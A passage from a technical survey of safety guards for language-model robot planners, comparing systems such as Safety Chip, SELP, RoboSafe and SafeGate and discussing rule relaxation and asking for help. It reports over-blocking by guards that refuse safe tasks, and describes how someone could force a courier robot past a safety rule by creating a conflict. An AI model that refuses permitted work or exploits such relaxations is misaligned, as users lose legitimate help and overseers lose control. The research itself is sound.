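A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its input and picks one. If the program blocks an action and queries the model again with the same input, the probabilities stay the same. A model that proposes the blocked action with probability $q$ each time needs $1/(1-q)$ proposals on average to propose a different action, which is four if $q$ is 0.75 and 100 if it is 0.99. Engineers often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely continuation, so it would propose the same blocked action every time.

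To keep the planner from proposing a blocked action again, the program can add the reason for the block to the model's input or remove the action from the model's options.

### Safety Chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early version of the loop with explanations. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. When the automaton finds a violation, another language-model call explains it using the rules, the blocked action and the resulting change of state. Because this call only explains a violation the automaton has already found, a poor explanation can waste time but can't let an unsafe action through.

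In one example, a robot has to put a book on a shelf under ten rules. The model's prompt contains a five-action plan for the task, but the rules require the robot to turn on a coffee machine before it picks up the book, and to put the mail on a table and visit the television after it shelves the book. After four blocked actions, the plan has grown to 17 actions. Two of the four were attempts to stop before the robot had met every outstanding requirement, which the automaton doesn't allow. Safety Chip therefore enforces some progress, unlike an ordinary safety shield.

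Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. With formulas that experts had checked, the robot broke no rules and completed 98% of its tasks. When the same language model received the rules in plain English without an automaton, it completed 96–100% but broke a rule in 38–46% of runs.

Without the expert check, Safety Chip's success rate fell to 76% on tasks that only required moving between rooms and to 88% on tasks that required handling objects. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistranslated rules. The robot was obeying rules nobody intended, which is over-restriction even if the automaton enforced them perfectly.

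Every simulated task was achievable under its rules, and every prompt included a worked example with a correct sequence of actions for the task. The model therefore had a good chance of finding another way after a block. The simulation did not cover cases where the rules left no way to complete the task.

In a smaller test on a four-legged Spot robot, Yang and colleagues ran three trials in which the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip aborted all three without breaking a rule, while two planners without it attempted the tasks and broke rules. This shows that the system can abort an impossible task, but three trials are too few to establish how reliably it distinguishes an impossible task from one that needs a long detour.

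### Removing blocked actions from the choice

In 2025, Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, took the other way out. Their planner sets the probability of a blocked action to zero and rescales the rest. If $B$ is the set of actions blocked at this step, every other action $a$ gets the probability

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{1-\sum_{b\in B} p(b)}.$$

In the paper's example, a drone's planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Visiting A first would break a rule. With A removed, B's probability rises to 0.76 and D's to 0.16, and the planner picks B. This applies a pre-shield's masking to a language model's output, so the planner can't select a blocked action at that step.

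Wu and colleagues compared SELP with Safety Chip on 500 test tasks in each of two simulated settings, a drone visiting rooms and a robot arm sorting blocks. A plan counted as safe if it met the whole task specification.

| System | Safe plans, drone | Safe plans, arm | Planning time, drone | Planning time, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s | 52.3 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s | 7.6 s |
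| SELP without extra training | 77.8% | 81.4% | 10.1 s | 11.9 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |

Masking clearly helped SELP, but the comparison with Safety Chip doesn't show that masking works better than explaining. SELP's planner was a small model trained on about 37,000 example plans for the drone and 29,000 for the arm, whereas Safety Chip used the much larger GPT-4 without this training. Without the training, SELP did worse than Safety Chip with the drone and better with the arm.

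Safety Chip's runs also had a limit of 30 prompts, and a run that reached the limit counted as a failure. Some failures may therefore be endless loops, but the safety rate doesn't separate these from plans that broke a rule.

All the test tasks had several feasible plans. SELP has no feedback mechanism for tasks where the planner has no usable action left, though Wu and colleagues suggest regenerating the plan.

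Later, *SafeDec* extended the approach to models that output a robot's movements directly, with rules in signal temporal logic. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also builds each action's preconditions and the goal into the constraints, so that every plan the model produces satisfies them. Treating whole actions as single units cut the memory this takes from over 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes. The guarantee depends on the encoded description of the world, and the method can't produce a plan for an impossible task.

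### Where the loop fails to end

Safety Chip and SELP both allow an action if the automaton can still reach a state that satisfies the rules. But an automaton built from the rules alone contains no map. Suppose the courier must visit the pharmacy before the Ward, and the pharmacy is locked. The automaton can still reach a satisfying state through the pharmacy, so the check blocks the Ward and lets the courier go anywhere else. A shield that solves the full game would find the problem at the start, because its model includes the locked door.

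A duty can trap the robot in the same way. If the robot must put the mail on a table before it finishes and there is no mail, the automaton blocks every attempt to finish.

The replanning loop can also terminate correctly at every step without the robot ever completing the task. Under the strict corridor rule and the passage rule, the model proposes the Corridor, then the Passage, and finally waiting, which the shield allows. The same thing happens at the next step. The explanations are all correct, but they can't help the model find a route because none exists.

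Designers usually cap attempts. A cap on attempts per step would never stop the courier, because the third proposal always passes. The cap has to cover the whole task, for example by limiting the number of steps without progress towards the Ward.

Reaching a cap doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the model may have failed to find a valid plan. If a finite model of the robot's surroundings exists, the program can then run a realizability check. If the task is realizable, the check can produce a strategy for the robot. If it isn't, an unrealizable core explains the failure better than another message about a single blocked action.

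### Keeping or discarding a whole plan

A guard can also check a complete plan at once. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such guard, RoboGuard. A language model that never receives the user's instruction turns general safety rules and the robot's current map into LTL formulas. RoboGuard then runs the proposed plan through an automaton for these formulas. If the plan satisfies them, RoboGuard returns the plan. Otherwise, it returns the safety formulas, and the robot's behaviour then has to satisfy only those.

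In this step, the published algorithm keeps either the whole proposed plan or none of it, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe the step as following the plan as closely as safety allows. Suppose the courier's plan is to deliver clean linen through the Corridor and then medicine through the Passage. If the second delivery breaks a rule, the algorithm discards both. If the safety formulas contain only prohibitions, the courier can satisfy them by standing still.

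In tests on ten safe tasks, the robot always succeeded, both with and without RoboGuard. However, ten successes in ten independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a system that tries to carry out the harmless part of an instruction. In one example, a user asks a robot to leave an oven on with its door open and to put an oven mitt on the counter. RuleGraph drops the request about the oven and plans only for the mitt.

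RuleGraph first makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and then merges these plans in stages. At every stage, a checker reports any violation and identifies the safe part of the plan before it, which the planner can keep. The planner also explains how its plan avoids harm, but the checker never receives this explanation, so a persuasive argument can't make up for an unsafe plan. If the planner can't satisfy its rules within a fixed number of attempts, the system revises the goal and starts again. If the revised goal is unchanged, the system returns no plan.

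On 97 long instructions, RuleGraph had a task success rate of 83.5% and carried out none of the harmful requests. Because language models do the checking, these results don't guarantee the same performance on other instructions. RuleGraph also discards any rule that would make a legitimate sub-task impossible. For the courier, it could discard the passage rule, because delivering medicine is legitimate. The robot would then complete its task by breaking a rule that the hospital may have had good reason to impose.

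### Adding a corrective step

Some hazards arise because the robot fails to do something. If it leaves a stove on, blocking its next action doesn't turn the stove off. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that blocks actions that are dangerous in the current situation, such as switching on a microwave with a fork inside, and also inserts a required step when the robot is about to miss it. After inserting the step, the guard returns the robot to its original plan.

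A vision-language model derives these requirements from the instruction before the robot starts. Each one requires an action to come before another, to follow another within a set number of steps, or to follow another immediately. For example, the robot may have to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. Short pieces of Python code check the requirements before each action.

After a correction, the robot can return to its original plan only if it is in the state the next step requires. If it has to put down a plate to turn off the stove, it must pick the plate up again before placing it on the table. The courier had a similar problem when its planner worked through a fixed list of commands.

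RoboSafe tested several guards with three language-model planners in a simulated household, on the SafeAgentBench benchmark. The table gives the average over the three planners.

| Guard | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 84.1% |
| Safety rules in the prompt (Poex) | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| General guard for software agents (GuardAgent) | 53.9% | 54.2% |
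| Hand-written rules (AgentSpec) | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Language model assesses each action (ThinkSafe) | 24.1% | 7.6% |
| RoboSafe | 89.0% | 4.8% |

ThinkSafe stopped almost as many hazardous tasks as RoboSafe, but it also made the robot fail at most of the safe ones. Putting safety rules in the prompt lowered success on safe tasks by 57 percentage points, yet the robot still carried out three-quarters of the hazardous ones. A guard can therefore be too strict on safe tasks and still too lax on hazardous ones, so making it stricter overall may not make the robot much safer.

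A separate set of long tasks required the robot to take precautions in a certain order or within a certain time. Without a guard, the planners produced a safe plan for 10.0% of these tasks, compared with 6.0% with ThinkSafe and 36.7% with RoboSafe. Inserting steps more than tripled the rate, but nearly two-thirds of the tasks still had no safe plan.

### Deciding before the robot plans

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, check the command before anyone plans how to carry it out. In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the possible hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person involved. A fixed set of rules then produces one of three outcomes:

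- **Reject**, if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
- **Defer**, if important information is missing, if a serious hazard is uncertain, or if the system's library has no safety conditions for a hazard. Missing information leads to a question for the user. A gap in the library stops the task until someone adds the conditions.
- **Authorize**, in all other cases, with a list of conditions that the robot must meet during the task.

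If a plan breaks these conditions, the planner has a fixed number of attempts to repair it before SafeGate rejects the task. If the robot breaks a condition during the task, it halts, and the monitor blocks every later action. This deadlock is intentional, so the robot must be able to halt safely.

Obi and colleagues tested the first decision on a benchmark of 230 commands they wrote themselves. The table gives the number of commands in each group, calculated from the published rates.

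| System | Safe: authorized, of 83 | Safe: deferred | Safe: rejected | Unsafe: authorized, of 100 | Ambiguous: deferred, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 66 | 7 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | Can't defer | 12 | 26 | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | Can't defer | 21 | 39 | Can't defer |

SafeGate authorized 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as simple classifiers, also authorized no unsafe commands, but only 51.8% and 12.0% of the safe ones. Obi and colleagues count every deferral as a block, so GPT-4o blocked 40 safe commands and SafeGate six. GPT-4o deferred all 40, while SafeGate deferred four and rejected two. If a person is available to answer, GPT-4o's main fault is asking too many questions, but if nobody is, a deferral stops the task just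 as a rejection does.

The zero in the unsafe column doesn't include the ambiguous commands, for which the correct response was to ask. An example is a command to bring someone a bottle whose contents aren't specified. SafeGate deferred only 13 of these 46 commands, while GPT-4o deferred 42, so SafeGate asked few unnecessary questions but also failed to ask many necessary ones. Even for the unsafe commands, zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

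SELP authorized 71 safe commands and SafeGate authorized 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. SELP authorized more unsafe commands than SafeGate partly because it takes its rules from the command itself, so it has no rule to enforce when a dangerous command doesn't contain one. Both language models in the test now have more capable successors, which might generate fewer unnecessary questions.

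### Counting over-blocking

These studies measure over-blocking at different points, so their percentages aren't comparable. SafeGate's 92.8% is the share of safe commands that pass the first decision. A robot could still fail all of those tasks if its planner couldn't meet the conditions. RoboSafe's 89.0% is the share of safe tasks that the robot completed, so failures unrelated to the guard also lower it. The drop from the completion rate without a guard, about seven percentage points, is a fairer measure of RoboSafe's over-blocking.

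A metric that measures only rule-following can miss over-blocking. *LAD-VF* (2025) uses feedback from formal verification to improve the planner's prompt, and scores driving plans by the share of 15 safety specifications they satisfy. If all 15 were prohibitions, a plan that left the robot parked could get a perfect score.

A robot's ability to recognise an impossible task needs a different test from its ability to refuse a harmful one. The hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench and in the tests of RoboGuard and SafeGate are mostly requests for something harmful, so a guard can refuse them based on the request. The courier's delivery is harmless and is impossible only because of the hospital's rules. Among the experiments described here, only Safety Chip's three robot trials clearly tested tasks that contradicted the robot's rules.

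A benchmark could test this with pairs of tasks that give the courier the same command. In the first task, the strict corridor rule would make delivery impossible. In the second, the weaker rule would apply and the Corridor would clear after a few steps. Solving the game beforehand would give the correct answer for each task. A system that never stops trying would fail the first task, and one that gives up too soon would fail the second.

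## Relaxing rules or goals when they cannot all be met

When a courier robot correctly recognises that it cannot deliver medicine within its specification, the hospital can get the medicine delivered only by changing part of the specification or letting the robot violate it. Repair rewrites the specification until the robot can meet it. Least-violating planning keeps the specification, assigns a penalty to each violation and looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty. Either method might send the courier through the Passage, but only repair changes the specification to permit that trip.

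### What a repair can change

A designer can repair an unrealizable specification by assuming more about the environment, asking less of the robot or giving it new skills.

A new assumption has to rule out the counterstrategy, which for the courier is a person who never leaves the Corridor. Any of these would do:

- Nobody ever enters the Corridor.
- The Corridor is clear at least once in any ten steps.
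- The Corridor is clear again and again.

The list runs from the strongest assumption to the weakest. A weaker assumption is less likely to fail but supports a weaker guarantee. For example, the last one supports no guarantee about delivery time.

Adding an assumption changes the tool's answer but not the hospital, so somebody has to make the assumption true, for example by asking staff not to stand in the Corridor. The same applies to assumptions drawn from a robot's dynamics. DeCastro and colleagues' assumption about the door is reliable only if something, such as a sensor, keeps the door open while the robot is near.

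Asking less of the robot can mean weakening a safety rule or the goal. The hospital could weaken the rule by allowing sealed boxes through the Passage, or weaken the goal by accepting delivery to a nurses' station on the Dock's side of the building.

Adam Pacheck and Hadas Kress-Gazit repair the robot's skills instead. Their method searches for changes to the skills that would make the task possible and checks whether the robot can physically carry out the changed skills. If it can't, the method adds this as a constraint and searches again. For the courier, the search might propose a route across a courtyard, and the physical check might find a step that the robot's wheels can't climb. This kind of repair keeps every rule and the goal, so it makes sense to try it first.

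### Repair while the robot is running

A designer can make all these repairs before the robot starts. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper revised in 2026, describes a system called RepairRL that makes them during operation. It combines a learned policy, a shield computed from a GR(1) specification, and a checker that compares events with the environment assumptions. When an event breaks an assumption, RepairRL pauses the policy and takes these steps:

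1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the robot can still meet all its requirements. If so, it computes a new shield and the robot continues.
3. If not, it computes a counterstrategy and weakens the requirements until that counterstrategy no longer defeats the robot. This can take several rounds.
4. It computes a shield for the weakened requirements.

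RepairRL rewrites the assumptions and requirements using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It learns from the record of events up to the violation when weakening assumptions, and from counterstrategies when weakening requirements. It tries smaller changes first, so it gives up a requirement completely only if every milder version fails.

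The researchers prove that the new specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the recorded events, and that any behaviour that met the old requirements also meets the new ones. The robot's current state is in the new winning region, so the robot still has a permitted action after the repair.

However, the theorem doesn't limit how much the repair can weaken the requirements. Even a specification that required nothing would satisfy every part of the theorem. The repair stays small only because of the order of the search.

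RepairRL would not help a courier that relies on the Corridor being clear again and again. No finite wait can break this liveness assumption, so the repair never starts. To address this, the paper suggests that the checker issue a warning after a long wait. If the assumption is instead that the Corridor is clear at least once in any ten steps, the tenth occupied step in a row breaks it and the repair can begin. The courier also needs somewhere safe to wait while the program computes the repair.

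### A mine pump and a submarine game

The researchers tested RepairRL on two simulated non-robot problems. In one, Minepump, a controller keeps water out of a mine. It must run the pump in the step after it detects high water, and keep the pump off in the step after it detects methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training, but in the evaluation both could occur at once, and when they do, no controller can obey both rules.

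RepairRL drops the assumption and weakens the water rule to

$$G\big((\mathit{highwater} \wedge \neg\mathit{methane}) \rightarrow X\,\mathit{pump}\big).$$

Weakening the methane rule would also have made the specification realizable. The paper weakens the water rule instead because it assumes that pumping near methane is highly dangerous. The two rules have the same logical form, so a program needs this information from someone who knows about mines.

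The table gives averages for the evaluation. The learned policies were trained ten times and evaluated over 20 episodes each time.

| Controller | Episodes that kept the repaired rules | Reward | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a shield | 0% | −672 | None |
| Learned policy, shield with both original rules | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | Not applicable |
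| Learned policy with RepairRL | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The shield with both original rules permitted no action when high water and methane coincided, so it let through whatever action the policy proposed. RepairRL followed the repaired rules in every episode and earned almost the same reward. The fixed controller also followed them but earned much less, because it runs the pump only when the water is already high. RepairRL's shield also lets the policy pump early, for example when electricity is cheap.

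The 100% score is for the repaired rules. Whenever high water and methane coincided, RepairRL kept the pump off, which broke the original water rule but counted as success. This scoring is reasonable because no controller could have resolved the conflict, but a score of 100% doesn't mean that the mine stayed dry.

The researchers also considered a version in which high water must always clear eventually. It was unrealizable because the methane might never go away. They repaired it by hand, adding the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row, which gives the controller time to pump the water out.

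The other test used a modified version of Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the evaluation, the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 of 64 units. A dive to the maximum depth and back takes 46 steps, which would use 46 units at the assumed rate but about 76 with the faster rate.

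In one published repair log, RepairRL removed the broken assumption, found that the specification had become unrealizable, and then removed the goals of rescuing divers in two of the depth zones. It kept the rule against running out of oxygen.

With the shield built from the original specification, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every evaluation episode. It never did with RepairRL, or with a shield that used the repaired rules from the start. That shield's average score was 76, compared with 59 for RepairRL, but with only five training runs and standard errors of 14 and 20, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the test gives no reason to prefer repair during operation when a designer can foresee the problem.

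The success rate for Seaquest covers only the oxygen rule, so the deleted rescue goals don't lower it. It could reach 100% even if every rescue goal were deleted.

Both tests also gave the checker clear facts, such as the oxygen level. A hospital robot would have to judge from its sensors whether an assumption had failed, and a false alarm could weaken its rules for no reason. The published algorithm has no step that restores a weakened rule.

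### Keeping the rules and pricing each breach

A planner that works with LTL rules usually combines the map of the robot's moves with an automaton for the rules. Each state in the resulting product automaton records where the robot is and what the rules still require. The product includes only moves that the robot can make and the rules permit. If the task is impossible, no path through the product completes it, and the planner returns nothing.

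Cai, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications*, use a relaxed product automaton, which also contains moves that break the rules. Each of these has a violation cost. Let $L(q)$ be the set of facts that are true at the robot's place $q$, such as "in the Passage" and "carrying medicine". Let $\mathcal{X}(s,s')$ contain every set of facts that would let the rule automaton go from state $s$ to state $s'$. The violation cost is

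$$v = \min_{\ell \in \mathcal{X}(s,s')} |L(q) \,\triangle\, \ell|,$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the facts that belong to one set but not the other. In other words, $v$ is the smallest number of facts that would have to be different for the move to be legal. For a courier in the Passage with medicine, it is 1, because the courier would break no rule if it were somewhere else or had no medicine.

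The planner then gives each move the weight

$$w = h + d + \beta v.$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of violation, and $h$ is infinite if the move breaks a hard rule and zero otherwise. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight. Any route with a finite total obeys every hard rule, if the map is correct. Because the relaxed product already contains the forbidden moves, the planner only has to change some weights when the robot discovers an obstacle.

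Cai and colleagues want the robot to obey its hard rules first, then its soft rules as far as possible, and then pursue other objectives. The penalty $\beta$ for breaking a soft rule puts soft rules ahead of distance only if $\beta$ is large enough. If $\beta$ is 10 and distances are in metres, the planner will break a soft rule once to avoid a detour of more than 10 metres.

*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adds probabilities to the relaxed product to cover robots whose movements are uncertain. A task counts as infeasible only if no policy has any chance of completing it, so a task with a one-in-a-million chance is feasible. The operator therefore also has to set the probability of success that the robot should reach.

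In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022) plan for vehicles whose equations of motion are unknown. In their example, a vehicle has to visit five regions, but obstacles completely surround some of them. A planner finds the least-violating path on the map, and a learned controller steers the vehicle from point to point along it. The planner does not account for how the vehicle moves, so the result also depends on how well the controller has learned to follow the path.

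### A courier and a person who stays

Suppose a person stands in the Corridor and doesn't leave. By the measure above, entering the occupied Corridor and entering the Passage with medicine both score 1. The hospital considers the Corridor breach much worse, so it sets a penalty of 100 for entering the occupied Corridor and 5 for a trip through the Passage with medicine. If delivery is a hard requirement, the courier takes the Passage.

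If delivery is a soft requirement, failing to deliver needs a penalty too. With a penalty of 50, the courier still takes the Passage. If the hospital sets the penalty too low, for example at 3, staying at the Dock gives the lowest total penalty, and the courier is idle again.

A planner that treats the person as a fixed part of the map sends the courier through the Passage at once, even if the person is about to leave. The hospital could also penalize delay, for example by 0.1 per step. With a breach penalty of 5, waiting is then worthwhile only if the Corridor clears within 50 steps, which the courier can't know in advance. The courier can wait for 50 steps and then take the Passage. If the person leaves in time, it incurs only the delay penalty. In the worst case, it incurs 5 for the delay and 5 for the breach, which is twice the penalty it would have incurred with perfect foresight.

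### Other ways to relax a task

Adding a penalty for each violation is one way to measure how far a robot departs from its task. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) compares the main ways. The courier examples in the table do not come from that paper.

| Kind of relaxation | What the planner minimises | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
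| Minimum violation | The steps one would have to delete from the record to make it acceptable | One step in the Passage |
| Minimum revision | The cost of substituting other tasks | Delivery to the nurses' station instead of the Ward |
| Hard and soft rules | The cost of the route, with a large penalty if the soft rules fail | The corridor rule is hard and the passage rule soft |
| Partial satisfaction | The work left undone | Two of three boxes delivered |
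| Deadline relaxation | The total delay | Leaving the Dock at step 7 instead of step 3 |

Kamale and colleagues show that one method can handle all of these. Users list the changes they would accept and assign each a penalty. The planner combines this list with the map and the specification in a three-way product, then uses a shortest-path search to find the acceptable plan with the lowest penalty.

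The list can also allow one group of tasks to be replaced with another. In one example, a robot that can't spend one time unit in one region may spend two in another, at a penalty. A hospital could use such a rule to require that any box left at the nurses' station go into the locked cabinet there. A planner that could substitute only one step at a time might leave the box on the counter.

The method covers tasks that end after a finite time, and it can offer only changes that somebody has listed. The restriction to listed changes is useful for safety rules because the planner can't add an exception that nobody has approved.

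### Weighted sums and strict priorities

When several rules can be broken, the planner has to compare violations of different rules. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) assigns each rule or task a reward, which the robot earns if it satisfies that rule or task over the whole run. The planner finds the behaviour with the highest total reward in one search, instead of trying every combination of rules. With 20 rules, there are more than a million combinations.

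Under this scheme, a rule counts as either kept or broken, so once the courier has broken the passage rule, breaking it again adds no penalty. Penalizing each breach avoids this, but then the penalties for many small breaches can add up to more than the penalty for a serious one.

Suppose the courier has 21 boxes of medicine to deliver while a person stands in the Corridor. It can carry them through the Passage one at a time, or pull them all through the Corridor on a trolley that is too wide for the Passage. The 21 trips through the Passage cost 105 and the single trip through the Corridor costs 100, so the planner sends the courier past the person. With 19 boxes, it would have chosen the Passage.

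Under a strict priority order, the planner compares corridor breaches first and considers passage breaches only to break a tie. The courier therefore uses the Passage whether there are 21 boxes or 21,000.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if the number of breaches has a limit. If the robot can break each rule at most $N$ times during a mission, the price $w_i$ of each rule must satisfy

$$w_i > N \sum_{j \text{ ranked below } i} w_j.$$

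If the robot makes at most 1,000 trips through the Passage, with a penalty of 5 per trip, the penalty for a corridor breach would have to be above 5,000. For a robot that works indefinitely, no finite penalty is high enough.

Relaxing goals in order of priority can also drop more of them than necessary. Tůmová and colleagues describe an earlier method that satisfies as many formulas as possible from the top of a list and stops at the first one it can't guarantee. Suppose the courier's list is, in order, the corridor rule, the passage rule, delivery and keeping the camera on. If a person might stay in the Corridor, the method can't guarantee delivery, so it stops there and doesn't require the camera to stay on, even though this wouldn't interfere with the other goals. A better method would skip delivery and continue down the list.

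Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, let designers rank only the rules they can agree on. Each rule measures how badly a behaviour breaks it. The hospital could rank the corridor rule above both the passage rule and delivery, without ranking those two against each other. If the Corridor is occupied, the rulebook then doesn't determine whether the courier should wait or take the Passage. The hospital can check for such gaps in advance and settle the question before a courier gets stuck.

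Strict priorities can also produce absurd results. The courier would make 21,000 trips to avoid one harmless moment beside a person. If the higher rule measures distance, a robot would break the lower rules any number of times to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by ignoring differences smaller than a set threshold, such as half a metre of clearance.

### Whether a safety rule should give way

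Weighting or ranking rules assumes that some may be relaxed, which is disputable for safety rules. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution when no safe action exists is to lower the safety requirements where possible. For example, a drone can't rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave very irregularly, so its operator may have to accept a small risk of one. They also describe shields that relax their risk limit during operation as the policy becomes more proficient, and tighten it when the policy learns behaviour that takes it near danger.

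The objection is that a rule guarantees nothing if it can be relaxed whenever it conflicts with another rule or goal. The conflict may arise when the rule matters most, as when a mine contains both high water and methane. Someone could also create the conflict on purpose. Anyone who wanted the courier to take medicine through the Passage, perhaps to steal it, would only have to stand in the Corridor. A faulty sensor that always reported a person there would have the same effect.

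But refusing to relax any rule doesn't restore the guarantee. In Minepump, the shield that kept both original rules had nothing to enforce once they conflicted, so the policy then acted without restriction. Planning for the conflict at least protected the more important rule.

The courier, by contrast, can stand safely at the Dock, so it can abandon the delivery without breaking any safety rule. If a robot can safely give up its task, it should normally do so before relaxing any safety rule. The exception is a task whose failure is itself dangerous, such as delivering urgent medicine.

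For such cases, the hospital can decide in advance which rules may yield, by how much and on whose authority. It could keep the weaker corridor rule as a hard rule and have the pharmacist who is responsible for the passage rule approve this exception:

*The courier may take medicine through the Passage once per delivery, and only if it has seen a person in the Corridor for ten steps in a row.*

The passage rule with this exception is still a safety property, so a shield can enforce it as strictly as any other. With the exception, a shield can also enforce an 11-step deadline for reaching the Ward, whatever people do. If the Corridor is clear at any of the first ten steps, the courier can enter it then. If not, it can enter the Passage at the tenth step. Either way, it reaches the Ward by the eleventh step. Under the original passage rule, the same deadline required the assumption that the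 Corridor is clear at least once in any ten steps.

A thief could still trigger the exception by standing in the Corridor for ten steps. But the hospital knows this beforehand and can limit the damage, for example by locking the medicine compartment or requiring a nurse's approval for each trip. If a conflict arises that nobody foresaw, there will be no exception for it, so the courier should keep its safety rules, give up the delivery if it can do so safely, and call for help.

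## Explaining, asking and refusing

A call for help is useful only if someone can act on it. If the courier reports only "task failed", a nurse has to walk to the Dock to find out why. The courier could instead explain the conflict, suggest another way to deliver the medicine, ask for missing information, or ask for permission to break a rule.

Each kind of question needs a different person to answer it. Suppose a nurse tells the courier to take "the box" to the Ward, but there are two boxes at the Dock.

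| What the courier lacks | Question | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the command | Which box? | The nurse who gave the command |
| A fact | Does this box contain medicine? | Anyone who can check |
| Permission | May the courier take medicine through the Passage once? | The pharmacist responsible for the passage rule |

The nurse needs no authority to tell the courier which box she meant, as long as it may deliver either one. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) gives the similar case of a robot that has to fetch "the cup" and sees two. Permission changes what the robot may do, so it counts only if it comes from someone responsible for the rule. A fact can sometimes make permission unnecessary, such as when the box contains linen and the passage rule therefore doesn't apply.

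### From a conflict to a sentence

Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built one of the first systems that accept a task in ordinary English and explain in English why a robot can't do it. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, describe an extended version. It works in four steps:

1. A parser finds the verb in each sentence and the words that belong to it. In "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms", it finds the action, the object, the starting point and the destinations. A database groups verbs with similar meanings, so "lug" and "haul" produce the same command as "carry".
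2. Templates turn the command into LTL.
3. The program records each step of the translation in a "generation tree", with the original sentence at the root and the formulas at the tips.
4. If no controller can meet the specification, the program finds a core and follows the tree back from the formulas in the core to the user's sentences.

For "Go to the hallway", the template creates a memory $m$, which is false at the start, and two formulas:

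$$G F\,m \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\big(X\,m \leftrightarrow (m \vee X\,\mathit{hallway})\big).$$

The first formula requires the memory to be true again and again. The second makes it true when the robot enters the hallway and keeps it true from then on, so a single visit is enough. This puts a one-time errand in the recurring form that GR(1) requires. "Don't go to the hallway" needs a different template because it is a safety rule, not a goal.

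In one of their hospital examples, the robot starts in the central hall with orders to keep its camera on at all times, never to use the camera in a restricted area, and to avoid the lounge. The hall is a restricted area, so the robot has no permitted first move. The explanation lists all three orders and the starting position. It includes the order to avoid the lounge because the lounge is unrestricted, and without that order the robot could step into it while switching on the camera. The camera ban produces a separate formula for every restricted area, but the explanation includes only the formulas for the three halls that matter.

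The system explains only one unreachable goal at a time. When a robot had to bring meals to six patient rooms without entering public areas, the system explained only why the robot couldn't serve the first room. It doesn't suggest repairs, and it can't explain failures that result from the way the robot moves. Its sentences are also repetitive. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) quotes one of them and argues that robots should explain themselves more naturally, briefly and tactfully.

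Lignos and colleagues had 14 people direct a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue game to test how well the system understood commands. It understood 526 of the 559 commands they analysed, or 94%. They had excluded another 69 commands, including typing errors, jokes and repeats of commands that the system hadn't understood. Counting all of these as failures would lower the rate to 84%. When the system failed, its replies often helped. For example, one user who read that the robot didn't know how to "walk" switched to a verb that worked. The study didn't test whether explaining conflicting rules helps people resolve them.

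### When to ask

A robot should ask for help when it would otherwise have to guess, but not so often that it saves nobody any work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask. The language model suggests four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and KnowNo uses the probability the model gives to each option's letter as its confidence in that option.

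These confidences can be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The designer collects $N$ example situations and labels the correct option in each. If the model's confidence in the correct option of example $i$ is $f_i$, the example gets the score

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f_i.$$

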